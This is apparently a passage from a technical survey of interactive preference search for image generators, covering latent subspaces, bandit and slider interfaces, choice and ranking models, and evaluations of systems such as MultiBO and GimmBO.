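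Härkönen and colleagues found that the first components control the largest visible changes. In all the models they studied, only about the first 20 changed the viewpoint or layout. With the cat generator, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and changed the cat's appearance. Doing the reverse kept the appearance and changed the pose. For StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, the first 100 components were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance, and the other 412 made subtle but visible changes.

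However, PCA ranks directions by how far the codes spread along them, which can differ from what a person cares about. In StyleGAN2's face model, the eleventh component controls hair colour most cleanly, so a search over the first four would leave it out. The components also mix features together. The second one turns the head but also changes the apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues got a fairly pure head rotation from it by changing the code only at the generator's first three layers. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that PCA directions can be highly entangled. They got cleaner changes from independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent instead of merely uncorrelated.

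### One direction per question

Nakashima and colleagues built their swipe interface on a PCA subspace of 4 to 16 directions. Even 16 numbers are a lot for a Gaussian process with fifty answers, so they divided the problem further. Each direction has its own Gaussian process, which models the person's liking as a function of that one coordinate. A bandit rule decides which direction to vary next. Each question then goes as follows:

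1. The bandit rule gives every direction a score and picks the highest.
2. The Gaussian process for that direction proposes a new value for its coordinate, using an acquisition function.
3. Every other coordinate takes the best value that its own model has found so far, and the program generates the picture.
4. The person compares the new picture with the previous one. The chosen direction gets a reward of 1 if the new picture wins and 0 if it loses.

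The score of direction $i$ at question $t$ is

$$U_i=\hat r_i+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the direction's average reward, $N_i$ is the number of times the program has varied it, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. This is another upper confidence bound, with a second term that is larger for directions the program has rarely tried.

Suppose there are four directions and $t=20$. (Real components mix features, so the labels are a simplification.)

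| Direction | Times varied | Wins | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Glasses | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| Head turn | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Lighting | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The program varies age. If the new picture loses, age's score falls to 0.97 and the next question varies glasses.

### When the directions interact

Separate models have much less to learn than a joint model. With five possible values per direction, 16 separate models cover 80 cases in total, while a joint model has to cover $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, combinations. But using separate models assumes that the best value for one direction doesn't depend on the values for the others.

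Suppose the person likes glasses on an older lawyer but not on a young one:

| | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 2 | 1 |
| Older | 1 | 3 |

If a search starts from the young face without glasses, changing only the age or only adding glasses makes the picture worse. The search would have to change both at once to find the best face. A joint model can propose that combination, but separate models cannot represent it. They also treat old answers as if they still applied. If the person rejected glasses on a young face, the glasses model still counts that answer against glasses after the face has aged.

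Interactions can also come from the generator. Härkönen and colleagues found an edit that adds wrinkles to adult faces but has almost no effect on a child's face. So even if the person liked wrinkles equally at every age, the objective $f$ would still have an interaction between the wrinkle and age directions.

The program can also credit the wrong direction for a win. Consecutive pictures often differ in two directions, because the program resets the coordinate it varied last time while varying a new one. Suppose the best face so far is a 45-year-old without glasses, with a value of 5. The program adds glasses, which lowers the value to 3, and the picture loses. Next, the program removes the glasses and raises the age to 60, for a value of 4. The person prefers this picture to the previous one because the glasses are gone. Age then gets a reward of 1, and its model wrongly records 60 as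 better than 45.

Comparing each new picture with the best one so far would avoid this mistake. One participant in the study was irritated when a picture they had rejected became the next one to compare against, and another suggested carrying the chosen picture forward. Nakashima and colleagues kept the previous picture as the reference because a phone screen has room for only one image.

Another weakness of the reward is that, late in a search, the bandit rule would start to favour directions that don't matter over ones that do. When a direction doesn't affect the person's liking, the new picture wins about half the time by chance. Once a direction that matters a lot has reached its best value, most changes to it make the picture worse, so the new picture wins less than half the time.

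### How well it worked

Nakashima and colleagues first tested the bandit method on a simulated user with a target face in mind. The simulated user always chose the picture more similar to the target, as measured by FaceNet, a face-recognition network. They used ten targets and subspaces of 4, 8 and 16 directions, and compared the method with ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation, which used one model for the whole subspace. The two methods did about equally well with 4 directions. The bandit method approached the targets faster with 8, and its advantage was larger with 16.

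This suggests that dividing the problem helps when there are many directions, even though the directions interact. However, the targets came from the search space itself, so the simulation can't show what a small subspace leaves out. FaceNet is also designed to recognise the same person from different angles, so it probably gives little weight to head rotation, one of the main things the first components change. This may favour a method that can ignore some directions.

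The study with fourteen people compared the bandit method, the single model and random pictures from the subspace. Each method ran with two subspace sizes, making six conditions. Each participant used every condition once, each time for a different occupation. Participants compared images on PCs, not phones, and rated each search from 1 to 7.

The paper's set-up describes subspaces of 4 and 16 directions, but one passage in the results refers to 4 and 8. The 8 is probably a mistake, since the later discussion of participants' comments again refers to 4 and 16. Participants rated whether they had reached their preferred image efficiently, and the bandit method's median rating was 2 points above the alternatives with 4 directions and 1 point above them with the larger number. With 4 directions, it also tended to need the fewest comparisons, and participants were more often satisfied with the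 final image.

The advantage was largest with 4 directions, although the simulation had found almost none there. Participants said that with the single model, most pictures hardly changed, and the changes they did see had little to do with what they wanted. They described the bandit method as a mixture of fine-tuning and occasional big changes. They may therefore have rated the bandit method higher partly because it felt more responsive.

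The bandit method also had a problem with similar images. With 4 directions, people found comparisons difficult under both methods and took longer to choose than with random pictures. One would expect this from the design, because once the models settle, every coordinate is at or near its best value and the next picture is almost the same as the last. One participant also wanted to change only the glasses, but other features kept changing too, probably because the components are entangled.

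The evidence is fairly thin. The fourteen participants were all aged 18 to 27, thirteen were men, and each condition had only fourteen ratings. People also reported reaching a preferred teacher more efficiently than a preferred librarian. Random assignment left only two or three participants for each combination of occupation and condition, so some of the differences between methods could come from the occupations.

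### Searching along a line

A slider lets the person search a line of codes in one question. Koyama, Sato and colleagues developed this method in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (2017) for tasks such as adjusting the colours of a photograph. One end of the slider is the best code so far, and the other is the code with the highest expected improvement. The person moves the slider until the picture looks best, then the program updates its model and draws a new line. The program can extend the line by a quarter, because people may be reluctant to choose the end of a slider.

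If liking falls with the square of the distance from an ideal code $w^*$, we can work out what an exact slider answer reveals. The codes on the slider are $a+tu$, where $a$ is one end, $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $t$ is the position. The best position is

$$t=u^\top(w^*-a),$$

which gives the ideal's coordinate along $u$. Sixteen exact answers in independent directions would therefore locate an ideal with 16 numbers, compared with at least 53 pairwise comparisons to find it to a tenth of the range.

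Real answers are less exact because people like the options near their favorite almost equally. The ideal may also lie beyond the end of the slider, in which case the answer gives only a bound on its position.

Koyama and colleagues don't use the formula above, since it depends on the shape of $f$. They treat the answer as a choice among three pictures, the chosen one $w_c$ and the two original ends $w_+$ and $w_{\mathrm{EI}}$, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

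$$P(w_c\text{ chosen})=\frac{e^{f(w_c)/b}}{e^{f(w_c)/b}+e^{f(w_+)/b}+e^{f(w_{\mathrm{EI}})/b}}.$$

With their setting of $b=0.01$, a picture whose value is 0.05 higher than both ends has a 98.7% chance of being chosen. The formula leaves out some information, such as that the person passed over the positions just to either side of the chosen one, but including more positions made no significant difference in their tests.

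They compared sliders with choosing between two pictures and choosing among four. In simulations with 2, 6 and 20 dimensions, each repeated 20 times, the slider search generally approached the maximum faster and ended closer to it. The other methods often made no progress for several rounds, probably because their early questions tested points at the edges of the space, where uncertainty is highest. A slider with one end on the edge still passes through the interior. However, the test function peaked at the exact centre, which probably favoured the slider.

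The slider search also did better when crowd workers matched a photograph's colours to a reference image, in three repetitions with six parameters. Each slider task took longer than a choice, but less than twice as long, and the search needed less than half as many rounds, so it probably took less time overall.

These results may not carry over fully to one person searching for a face. Each answer in the crowd experiment was the median from at least five workers. Each worker did the task twice, once with the slider reversed, and the program discarded anyone whose two answers differed by more than a quarter of the slider's length. One person's answers would be noisier. Koyama and colleagues also expected at most about a dozen parameters, far fewer than a StyleGAN code has.

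### Planes and blends

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) replaced the line with a plane. The person looks at a grid of pictures from the plane, zooms in on a good area and picks the best picture. By the same reasoning as for the slider, an exact answer gives two of the ideal's coordinates instead of one. In simulations, planes were much more effective than lines, and planes chosen by Bayesian optimisation were significantly better than random ones. Novices used the grid to find photo colours they were satisfied with. Each question has more pictures to look at, though, so asking fewer questions may not reduce the person's work.

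Chong and colleagues extended the idea beyond two dimensions and applied it to image generators. Their program proposes several candidate codes, and the person mixes them with one slider per candidate. If the candidates are $w_1,\dots,w_k$ and the sliders set the weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k$, the generator makes the picture from the code $\beta_1w_1+\dots+\beta_kw_k$. The candidates therefore define the subspace, and the program replaces them after each answer.

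The person can also edit the image directly, for instance by painting on it. The program then adds a term to its acquisition function that favours candidates resembling the edit. An edit can give the program much more information than a choice, and Chong and colleagues found that people did better with their system than with a drawing-based tool. But Nakashima and colleagues describe adjusting several sliders and editing images as mentally demanding, which was one of their reasons for using swipes.

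### Directions that depend on the current picture

PCA gives the same directions everywhere in the latent space, but a direction that ages one face may do something else to another. *Human-in-the-loop differential subspace search in high-dimensional latent space* (2020) instead describes a method that finds new directions at each picture. It starts with $J_s$, the generator's matrix of pixel changes, and factorises it by singular value decomposition:

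$$J_s=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in latent space, $u_i$ is the pattern of pixel changes it produces, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change for a small step. The program picks one of the $v_i$ at random, with directions that have larger singular values more likely to be picked, and puts a slider along it. If the chances are proportional to the singular values, directions with values of 8, 1.5 and 0.5 would have chances of 80%, 15% and 5%. The random choice matters because always picking the direction with the largest value could mean that some directions are never explored.

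The person moves the slider to the best picture, and the program calculates new directions there. The search ends when no slider improves the picture. Unlike the slider search of Koyama and colleagues, this search needs no model of what the person likes. The program uses each answer to choose where to go next, but not to predict how much the person would like other pictures.

The method did better than the alternatives in simulations, and people in a user study explored complex generators more efficiently with it. *TexSenseGAN* (Zhang, Terui and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to vibrations that imitate the feel of materials. People used a slider to bring a generated vibration closer to a real one. Choosing among five types, participants then identified the generated vibrations correctly 58% of the time, compared with 74% for real vibrations and 20% for guessing. So people can get useful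 results with the method, though the errors could come from the generator as well as the search.

A large change in the pixels isn't always a change the person cares about. If a step shifts the brightness of 600,000 background pixels by 10 levels each, the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is about 7,700. If another step changes 10,000 pixels around the mouth by 60 levels each, the total is 6,000. The background direction would have the larger singular value, although most people would care more about the change to the mouth.

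A similar calculation works for diffusion models. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a way to find local directions by calculating how a small change to the noisy image affects the network's internal features. In Stable Diffusion, these directions also depend on the prompt, so a program would have to recalculate them if the person changed the prompt.

### A map of small neighbourhoods

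Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, divide a large sample of codes into overlapping neighbourhoods and run PCA separately in each. Each neighbourhood therefore has its own set of directions, whereas other methods use one set for the whole space or compute a new set for every picture. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) gives a reason for doing this. If no set of directions is ideal everywhere in a latent space, any method that looks for one can have only limited success.

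The program chooses the size of a neighbourhood by drawing balls of increasing radius around sample codes and measuring the spread of the codes inside. Along a real direction of variation, the spread grows in proportion to the radius. Spread caused by the curvature of the space grows with the square of the radius, and spread caused by noise stays about the same. The program uses the largest radius at which curvature is still unimportant.

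This analysis estimated that a wild-animal image generator's codes vary locally in about five directions. Six local directions represented the codes more accurately than eight global ones. The person sees a map with a thumbnail for each neighbourhood, picks a neighbourhood, and explores grids of pictures along its main directions.

However, the more accurate fit didn't help people get closer to a target. Fifteen students each recreated six animal pictures with this interface and the same six with GANSlider, which has one slider for each global component. Both interfaces used eight directions. The final distances from the targets were similar, but the local method took more time and interactions. Li and colleagues show a selected example where the local method's picture looked closer to the target even though its measured distance was larger, but this is only one case.

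The extra work of finding the right neighbourhood may explain the result. If each number must be accurate to a tenth of its range, going from eight directions to six saves at least $2\times3.32=6.6$ error-free comparisons. But picking one of 100 neighbourhoods takes $\log_2 100=6.6$ comparisons, which cancels the saving. In practice a neighbourhood also covers a smaller range, so its coordinates need less refinement, and a map lets people rule out many neighbourhoods at a glance. Participants thought the map was good for choosing a starting point and the sliders were better for fine-tuning. In a search by comparisons, the person could first pick a neighbourhood on a map and then compare pairs within it.

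### How small should the subspace be?

Searching a smaller subspace takes fewer questions, but the subspace may not contain the picture the person wants. Nakashima and colleagues generated random pictures from their subspaces and found a wide variety with 8 and 16 directions, but only similar-looking faces with 4. A participant who saw random pictures from the smallest subspace noticed that earlier images kept coming back.

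A rough calculation shows how the two effects balance. Suppose the ideal code has a variance of $\lambda_i$ along component $i$, and the person's answers provide $B$ bits, which the program divides equally among the first $m$ components. At best, each bit halves the error in one coordinate, so the squared error falls to a quarter. The total expected squared error is then about

$$4^{-B/m}\sum_{i\le m}\lambda_i+\sum_{i>m}\lambda_i.$$

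The first sum is the error inside the subspace, and the second is the error from the components left out. Answers can reduce only the first. If the variances fall as $1/i$ (an illustrative assumption, not measured in StyleGAN), fifty answers leave the following share of the original squared error.

| Directions searched | 90% of answers right | 75% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 71% |
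| 8 | 61% | 68% |
| 16 | 55% | 72% |
| 32 | 59% | 80% |
| 64 | 70% | 87% |
| 512 | 93% | 97% |

Of these sizes, 16 directions is best when answers are reliable and 8 is best when they are less reliable, so a smaller subspace suits a person who often contradicts themselves. The remaining errors are large even in the best case, because more than half the variance lies outside the first 16 components. If the real variances fall faster than assumed here, the errors will be smaller.

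Users can be satisfied even when the error in the code is large. In the avatar study, some participants were happy with their final picture in both sizes of subspace, including some whose final face differed from the one they had first imagined. Four directions may be enough for someone who wants any convincing lawyer, but recreating a particular face would probably take many more, since even 100 components leave out visible details.

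Changing the subspace during the search means that no picture is ruled out from the start. The sliders of Koyama and colleagues can point in any direction in the latent space, and differential subspace search can explore different directions at each step. Each question still explores only a line, so reaching a distant picture can take many questions.

The person could also help choose the subspace. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) describes how to build one from a few example images, with one image per dimension. For example, five pictures of sports cars define a five-dimensional space of cars. For a diffusion model, averaging the starting noise of the five images would not work well, because averaging five independent noise lists cuts the standard deviation by more than half. The method transforms each combination to correct this.

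*PolyGandr* (Li, Li et al., 2026) lets people define a direction by contrasting examples. For example, a person can get a direction for hair length by subtracting the average code of several short-haired faces from that of several long-haired faces, then apply it to any other face. Li and colleagues treat this as an approximation, because a direction that works near one picture may not work near another. They have tested the interface only in demonstrations and a small exploratory study with one engineering expert, so its effect on the number of questions a person must answer is unknown.

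Examples make the subspace more likely to contain what the person wants, provided they can find suitable ones. If none of the five example lawyers wears glasses, a blend of them probably won't either.

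## Asking for a choice or ranking among several images

A program can get more information from each question by showing several pictures at once. A choice among $K$ pictures has $K$ possible answers and carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so picking one of four gives up to 2 bits, twice the maximum for a pair. Ranking the best five of eight pictures has $8\times7\times6\times5\times4=6{,}720$ possible answers, so it gives up to 12.7 bits. But these questions take longer to answer, so asking fewer may not save time.

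### One choice among several pictures

With a larger set, the logit model still assumes that the person picks the picture with the highest noisy impression. The probability that they pick $x_i$ from the set $x_1,\dots,x_K$ is

$$P(x_i\text{ chosen})=\frac{e^{f(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_j)}}.$$

This is the softmax formula, which is the same as the logit formula for two pictures. Gaussian noise gives no exact formula for more than two pictures, so Rajagopalan and colleagues use softmax.

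The rest of the calculation works as it does for pairs. If the person picks $a_k$ in question $k$, and $P_{kj}$ is the fitted probability of picking $x_{kj}$, the most probable values are

$$\hat f(w)=\sum_k\Big[k(w,a_k)-\sum_j P_{kj}\,k(w,x_{kj})\Big].$$

Each answer raises a code's value according to its similarity to the winner and lowers it according to its average similarity to all the pictures shown. For example, if the person picks one of four uncorrelated pictures, the winner's value becomes $+0.58$ and each loser's becomes $-0.19$. After a choice between two, the values are $+0.34$ and $-0.34$. The gap between winner and loser is only slightly wider with four pictures (0.77 against 0.67), but the answer gives the program information about four pictures instead of two.

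A program can sometimes record such a choice without asking a question. *BO as Assistant* (Koyama and Goto, 2022) describes a design tool that shows three suggestions beside the designer's current version. If the designer asks for new suggestions, the tool records the current version as preferred to all three.

The softmax formula can predict choices poorly when some pictures are nearly identical. Suppose a person likes a bearded lawyer and a clean-shaven lawyer equally, so each wins half the time. If the program adds a second, almost identical bearded lawyer, the formula cuts the clean-shaven lawyer's chance from a half to a third. A real person would probably still pick him about half the time, because the two bearded faces share the same appeal and faults. Showing a varied set of pictures avoids this problem.

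Rajagopalan and colleagues also let the person pick several pictures if they seem equally good or have different things in common with the target. If $A$ is the set of pictures picked, the probability is

$$P(A)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\sum_{x\in A}f(x)\big)}{\prod_{j=1}^{K}\big(1+e^{f(x_j)}\big)-1}.$$

A person who can pick one or more of four pictures has 15 possible answers, so each answer gives up to 3.9 bits of information. The formula reduces to softmax only if the person has to pick exactly one picture, although Rajagopalan and colleagues say it does so when the person picks one. If all four values are zero, the formula gives each picture a 1-in-15 chance of being the only pick, while softmax gives it a 1-in-4 chance.

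The formula also depends on the overall level of the values, which a forced choice can't reveal. Raising all four values from 0 to 2 increases the chance that the person picks all four pictures from 7% to 60%, so picking all four is evidence that they are all good.

### Turning a ranking into pairs

A ranking is a series of choices. The person picks the best picture, then the best of those left, and so on. If each choice follows the softmax formula, the probability of a full ranking $x_1\succ x_2\succ\dots\succ x_K$ is

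$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{f(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{f(x_j)}}.$$

Under the Plackett–Luce model, a person ranking three pictures valued 2, 1 and 0 puts the best one first 67% of the time and then picks the middle one over the worst 73% of the time, so they give the correct ranking 49% of the time.

Standard software for preference learning often accepts only pairs, and Liu and colleagues break each ranking into pairs. If the person ranks the best $k$ of $N$ pictures, the number of pairs is

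$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}+k(N-k).$$

The first part counts the pairs among the ranked pictures, and the second counts the pairs in which a ranked picture beats an unranked one. Ranking the best five of eight gives $10+15=25$ pairs.

Twenty-five separate comparisons could carry 25 bits, almost twice the 12.7 bits in the ranking. The ranking carries less because some of its pairs follow from others. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, then A over C adds no information. Comparing the same three pictures in separate pairs has eight possible outcomes, but two of them are circular and can't come from a ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs from one ranking are independent if they have no picture in common. Eight pictures give at most four such pairs.

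Treating the pairs as independent is the wrong model of the data, but it doesn't necessarily bias the estimated values. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that estimates made by splitting full rankings into pairs approach the true values as the data grow, though the exact ranking formula gives more precise estimates with enough data. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

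Under the Plackett–Luce model, a top-five list should not cause bias, although *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) points out that other partial rankings can be a problem. At each place in the list, the odds that the person picks $a$ rather than $b$ are $e^{f(a)-f(b)}$, the same as in a comparison of the two. The bias comes from other ways of selecting pairs. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) found that even a biased method can have a smaller error than an unbiased one when there is little data, because its estimates vary less.

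Splitting a ranking into pairs makes the estimates look more certain than they are. For eight equally good pictures under the logit model, the 25 pairs from a top-five ranking count as about three times as much evidence as the ranking contains. Before allowing for the prior, this makes the margins of error about 1.7 times too narrow, so a search that relies on them would explore too little. A simple correction is to give each pair less weight. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) weights each pair from a ranking of $K$ pictures by $1/(K-1)$, mainly so that long rankings don't dominate short ones.

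### MultiBO: choosing among four pictures

MultiBO, a system by Rajagopalan and colleagues, starts from the best picture a person could get with a written prompt. It uses Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and searches over distortions of the model's self-attention features. The starting noise would also be a natural thing to search, but Rajagopalan and colleagues put its size at about 16,000 numbers.

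Self-attention is the step in which each position in the picture gathers information from other positions. Arrays called queries and keys determine which positions it draws on, and arrays called values hold what it receives, such as colour and texture. MultiBO treats these arrays like images and warps them in two steps:

1. An affine transformation shifts, scales, shears and rotates the whole array.
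2. A thin-plate spline bends it smoothly around nine control points, which allows local changes.

If each control point can move in two directions, the spline has 18 parameters, and the affine part adds only a few more. The program applies the warp during the first fifth of the denoising steps, when the layout is still forming. Rajagopalan and colleagues chose to warp layers 34 to 64 because warping layers 1 to 24 destroyed the content of the picture and warping layers 64 to 70 changed very little.

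The program then has to choose four warps to show. Finding the four that are jointly most useful would take a lot of computation, so MultiBO calculates only one proposal, $w_{\mathrm{EI}}$, the code with the highest expected improvement. It places anchor points between this proposal and the best code so far, $\hat w$, and adds a random change to each:

$$w_i=\hat w+\gamma_i\,(w_{\mathrm{EI}}-\hat w)+\delta_i,\qquad 0\le\gamma_i\le1.$$

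For example, if $\hat w=(0.2,0.4)$, $w_{\mathrm{EI}}=(0.8,0.1)$ and the weights $\gamma_i$ are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the anchors are $(0.2,0.4)$, $(0.4,0.3)$, $(0.6,0.2)$ and $(0.8,0.1)$. The set therefore includes both small changes to the current favourite and a bolder proposal.

The random changes $\delta_i$ keep the pictures from all lying on one line. To choose their directions, the program measures the slope of the estimated preference at many points near $\hat w$ and averages the results in a matrix,

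$$C=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla\mu(w_h)\,\nabla\mu(w_h)^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the estimated preference changes fastest. The program keeps the directions before the largest proportional drop in eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 9, 4, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest proportional drop is from 4 to 0.2, so the program keeps two directions.

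Rajagopalan and colleagues describe these as the directions with the greatest visual effect, but they calculate them from the estimated preference, not from the picture. A direction that changes the picture a lot would be left out if the estimate did not yet reflect that it mattered to the person. This is a risk early in the search, when the estimate rests on only a few answers.

### How close MultiBO came to the target

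In each test, a person chose a target picture and then answered 50 questions, each showing four pictures. Thirty outside volunteers then saw the results of eight methods and picked the two closest to the target.

| Method | Win rate | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBO with a person | 70.8% | 1.31 |
| MultiBO with an automatic similarity score | 31.8% | 2.36 |
| DEMON with a person | 15.6% | 2.67 |
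| Best of the other five | 11.3% | 2.73 |

Ranks run from 1 to 3, where 3 means the picture was not in the volunteer's top two. The win rates of all eight methods add up to 151%, so they can't be shares of a single vote. However, the average ranks are consistent with the win rates, and the volunteers largely agreed (Kendall's $W$ was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The comparison with DEMON is the most useful for judging the search method, because both systems used a person's choices. DEMON adjusts the noise during generation and treats each choice as a score of $+1$ or $-1$. It stopped improving after about 30 rounds. The other five methods optimised general measures of image quality and used no information about the target, so it is unsurprising that MultiBO beat them.

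MultiBO got the general content of its targets nearly right, but many details remained wrong. Rajagopalan and colleagues measured closeness to the target with two automatic scores. CLIP similarity compares general content, and higher is better. LPIPS measures differences in detail, and lower is better. MultiBO reached 0.94 on CLIP and 0.55 on LPIPS. A program that was given the target image and could steer directly towards it reached 0.98 and 0.20.

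### Were four pictures better than two?

Rajagopalan and colleagues also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version, 50 rounds | CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Four pictures, attention warps | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Two pictures, attention warps | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Six pictures, attention warps | not reported | 0.54 |
| Ten pictures, attention warps | not reported | 0.64 |
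| Four pictures, 100-number latent subspace | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The four-way version was clearly better than the pairwise version after the same number of rounds. But 50 four-way rounds show 200 pictures and provide at most 100 bits, while 50 pairwise rounds show 100 pictures and provide at most 50 bits, so the limit is half a bit per picture in both versions. The test therefore shows that one four-way question helps more than one pairwise question, which we would expect anyway. Showing that it helps more than two pairwise questions would require comparing 50 four-way rounds with 100 pairwise rounds.

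Comparing the two versions after the same number of rounds would be fair if the number of rounds determined how long a session takes. This is roughly true if the person spends most of the session waiting for pictures and the program can generate four as quickly as two. Rajagopalan and colleagues mention the wait between rounds but don't report how long people took to answer, so we can't compare the two versions at equal time.

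The pairwise search also did surprisingly poorly. It scored 0.81 on CLIP similarity, below the 0.84 and 0.85 of two image generators that were trained on people's general preferences and had no information about the target. The pairwise search may therefore have made little progress, and it is hard to guess what another 50 rounds would have done.

Showing six pictures instead of four barely helped, and showing ten made the result worse. Under the softmax model, adding pictures should never reduce the information in a choice, even though it makes the best picture less likely to win. If one picture is worth 1 more than each of the others, it wins 73% of the time against one rival, 48% against three and 23% against nine, but the model already accounts for this drop. The worse result with ten suggests that people chose less carefully than the model assumed, which is also how Rajagopalan and colleagues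 explain it. They ran only three trials per target and give no margins of error, so the difference between four and six is probably too small to be meaningful.

Other researchers have also kept their sets small. Koyama and Goto chose three suggestions as a compromise between including a good one and not overwhelming the designer. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier advice to have people compare at most seven options.

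In the last row of the table, a 100-number subspace of the noisy image replaces the attention warps. Finding 100 numbers to one decimal digit takes at least 332 bits, and 50 four-way choices provide at most 100 bits, so a poor result was likely. The comparison changes both the number of dimensions and the kind of change to the picture, so it is weak evidence that searching attention features works better than searching the noise. A latent subspace of about twenty numbers would have been a better test.

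### GimmBO: ranking mixtures of adapters

In GimmBO, a system by Liu and colleagues, the user ranks images and the system searches over 20 to 30 adapter weights. These weights change the generator's parameters, so they are not a latent code. The same search method applies because it needs only a repeatable way to turn a list of numbers into a picture, with similar lists usually giving similar pictures. The prompt and the starting noise stay fixed, and $s$ now stands for the whole process of mixing the adapters and generating the picture.

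Adapter weights have some structure that a latent code lacks. Each weight belongs to one adapter, and a weight of zero turns that adapter off. Liu and colleagues looked at 20,780 images from Civitai, a website where people share adapters and images made with them. About two thirds of the images used adapters, and most of those combined two to nine. The weights usually added up to between 1 and 3.

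Random mixtures look nothing like this. Twenty random weights between 0 and 1 add up to 10 on average, and such a large total often produces an incoherent picture. GimmBO therefore starts by searching only mixtures that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\le2.$$

For ten adapters, this region is about 0.03% of the full space, and for thirty it is less than $10^{-21}$%. Picking random mixtures and discarding those over the limit would take far too long. Instead, the program starts with a total of 2 and gives each adapter in turn a random fraction of what is left, up to a maximum weight of 1. With random fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first three weights are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.14, which leaves 0.56 for the rest. Earlier adapters tend to get larger weights, so the program shuffles the order each time. It also sets weights below 0.1 to zero in the starting mixtures.

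GimmBO's Gaussian process has a sparse prior, which assumes that most adapters have almost no effect on the person's liking unless the answers suggest otherwise. This helps because a few answers can't determine a separate length-scale for every number. The program also averages over many plausible sets of length-scales instead of settling on one. To keep this fast, it first infers the most probable value of each picture from the pairs and then treats these values as direct scores. This discards the uncertainty in the inferred values, though GimmBO's upper confidence bound may partly compensate by putting a large weight of 9 on the standard deviation.

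The search has two stages:

1. For about ten rounds, it considers all the adapters and keeps the total weight at or below 2.
2. It then keeps only the adapters in the person's top-ranked mixture and adjusts their weights freely between 0 and 1 for nine more rounds.

The first stage may reduce twenty numbers to three or four, which makes fine-tuning much easier. But if it drops an adapter the person needs, the second stage can't bring it back.

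Each round shows eight new pictures along with the current favourite and earlier pictures, up to ten in all. The earlier ones don't need to be generated again, and they help the program put values from different rounds on the same scale. The person ranks the best five. The screen lists the pictures in the order the model predicts, which saves effort but could also bias people's rankings towards that order.

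### The tests of GimmBO

Liu and colleagues first tested GimmBO with a program that ranked pictures by their similarity to a hidden target. They ran the test five times for each of 30 targets, each made from a known mixture of 20 adapters. GimmBO got closer to the targets than methods that adjusted one slider at a time, and closer than Sequential Gallery, an earlier system in which a person picks the best picture from a plane. It also got closer than Sequential Gallery with 30 and 40 adapters.

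Sequential Gallery was at a disadvantage here. It centres each plane on the favourite, which works well if the best settings are in the middle of their ranges. In a good mixture most adapters are at zero, so the favourite is at the edge of the space and much of the plane falls outside the space. The program moves the points that fall outside back to the edge, which can produce duplicate pictures.

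The test also removed the zoom. In the original method, from *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, the person clicks four times, zooming in on a 5×5 grid each time. The four clicks lead to one of 3,721 points, which can carry up to 11.9 bits. The program records them as a single choice in which the chosen picture beats those at the centre and four corners of the plane. Six people using this version to adjust photo colours took an average of 14.8 seconds per plane and were usually satisfied after about five planes. They could work this quickly because a computer can recolour a photograph almost instantly. A diffusion model would have to generate a new grid for each zoom, so Liu and colleagues allowed only one click on a 3×3 grid, which carries at most 3.2 bits.

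They then tested variants of GimmBO. Ranking the top five pictures worked better than picking only the best, and limiting the total weight to 2 worked better than limiting it to 1 or not limiting it. Showing earlier pictures again also helped. But even when the person picked only one picture and saw no earlier ones, GimmBO did much better than Sequential Gallery. Most of its advantage therefore came from searching a better part of the space, and the ranking added a smaller improvement.

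Twelve people with backgrounds in computing or machine learning then tried three interfaces: GimmBO's ranking, the 3×3 gallery, and a set of sliders, one per adapter. They used each for 20 rounds, trying to match a target picture on the screen. They had to judge overall visual similarity and style and ignore their own taste, so the study measured how well people could match a picture, which is easier than finding one they only imagine. GimmBO's average was above 0.9, the highest of the three, on an automatic similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. It also identified the right adapters more reliably, whereas people using the other interfaces tended to include unnecessary ones.

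Ranking was also by far the slowest way to answer.

| Interface | Time per round | Time for 20 rounds | GimmBO rounds in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (GimmBO) | 50.5 s | 16.8 min | 20 |
| Sliders | 34.7 s | 11.6 min | 14 |
| Gallery | 10.6 s | 3.5 min | 4 |

These times leave out the 10 to 15 seconds it took to generate each batch. When Liu and colleagues compared the results at equal time, GimmBO was still ahead. Its pictures after 14 rounds were closer to the target than the slider pictures after 20, and its pictures after 4 rounds were closer than the gallery pictures after 20.

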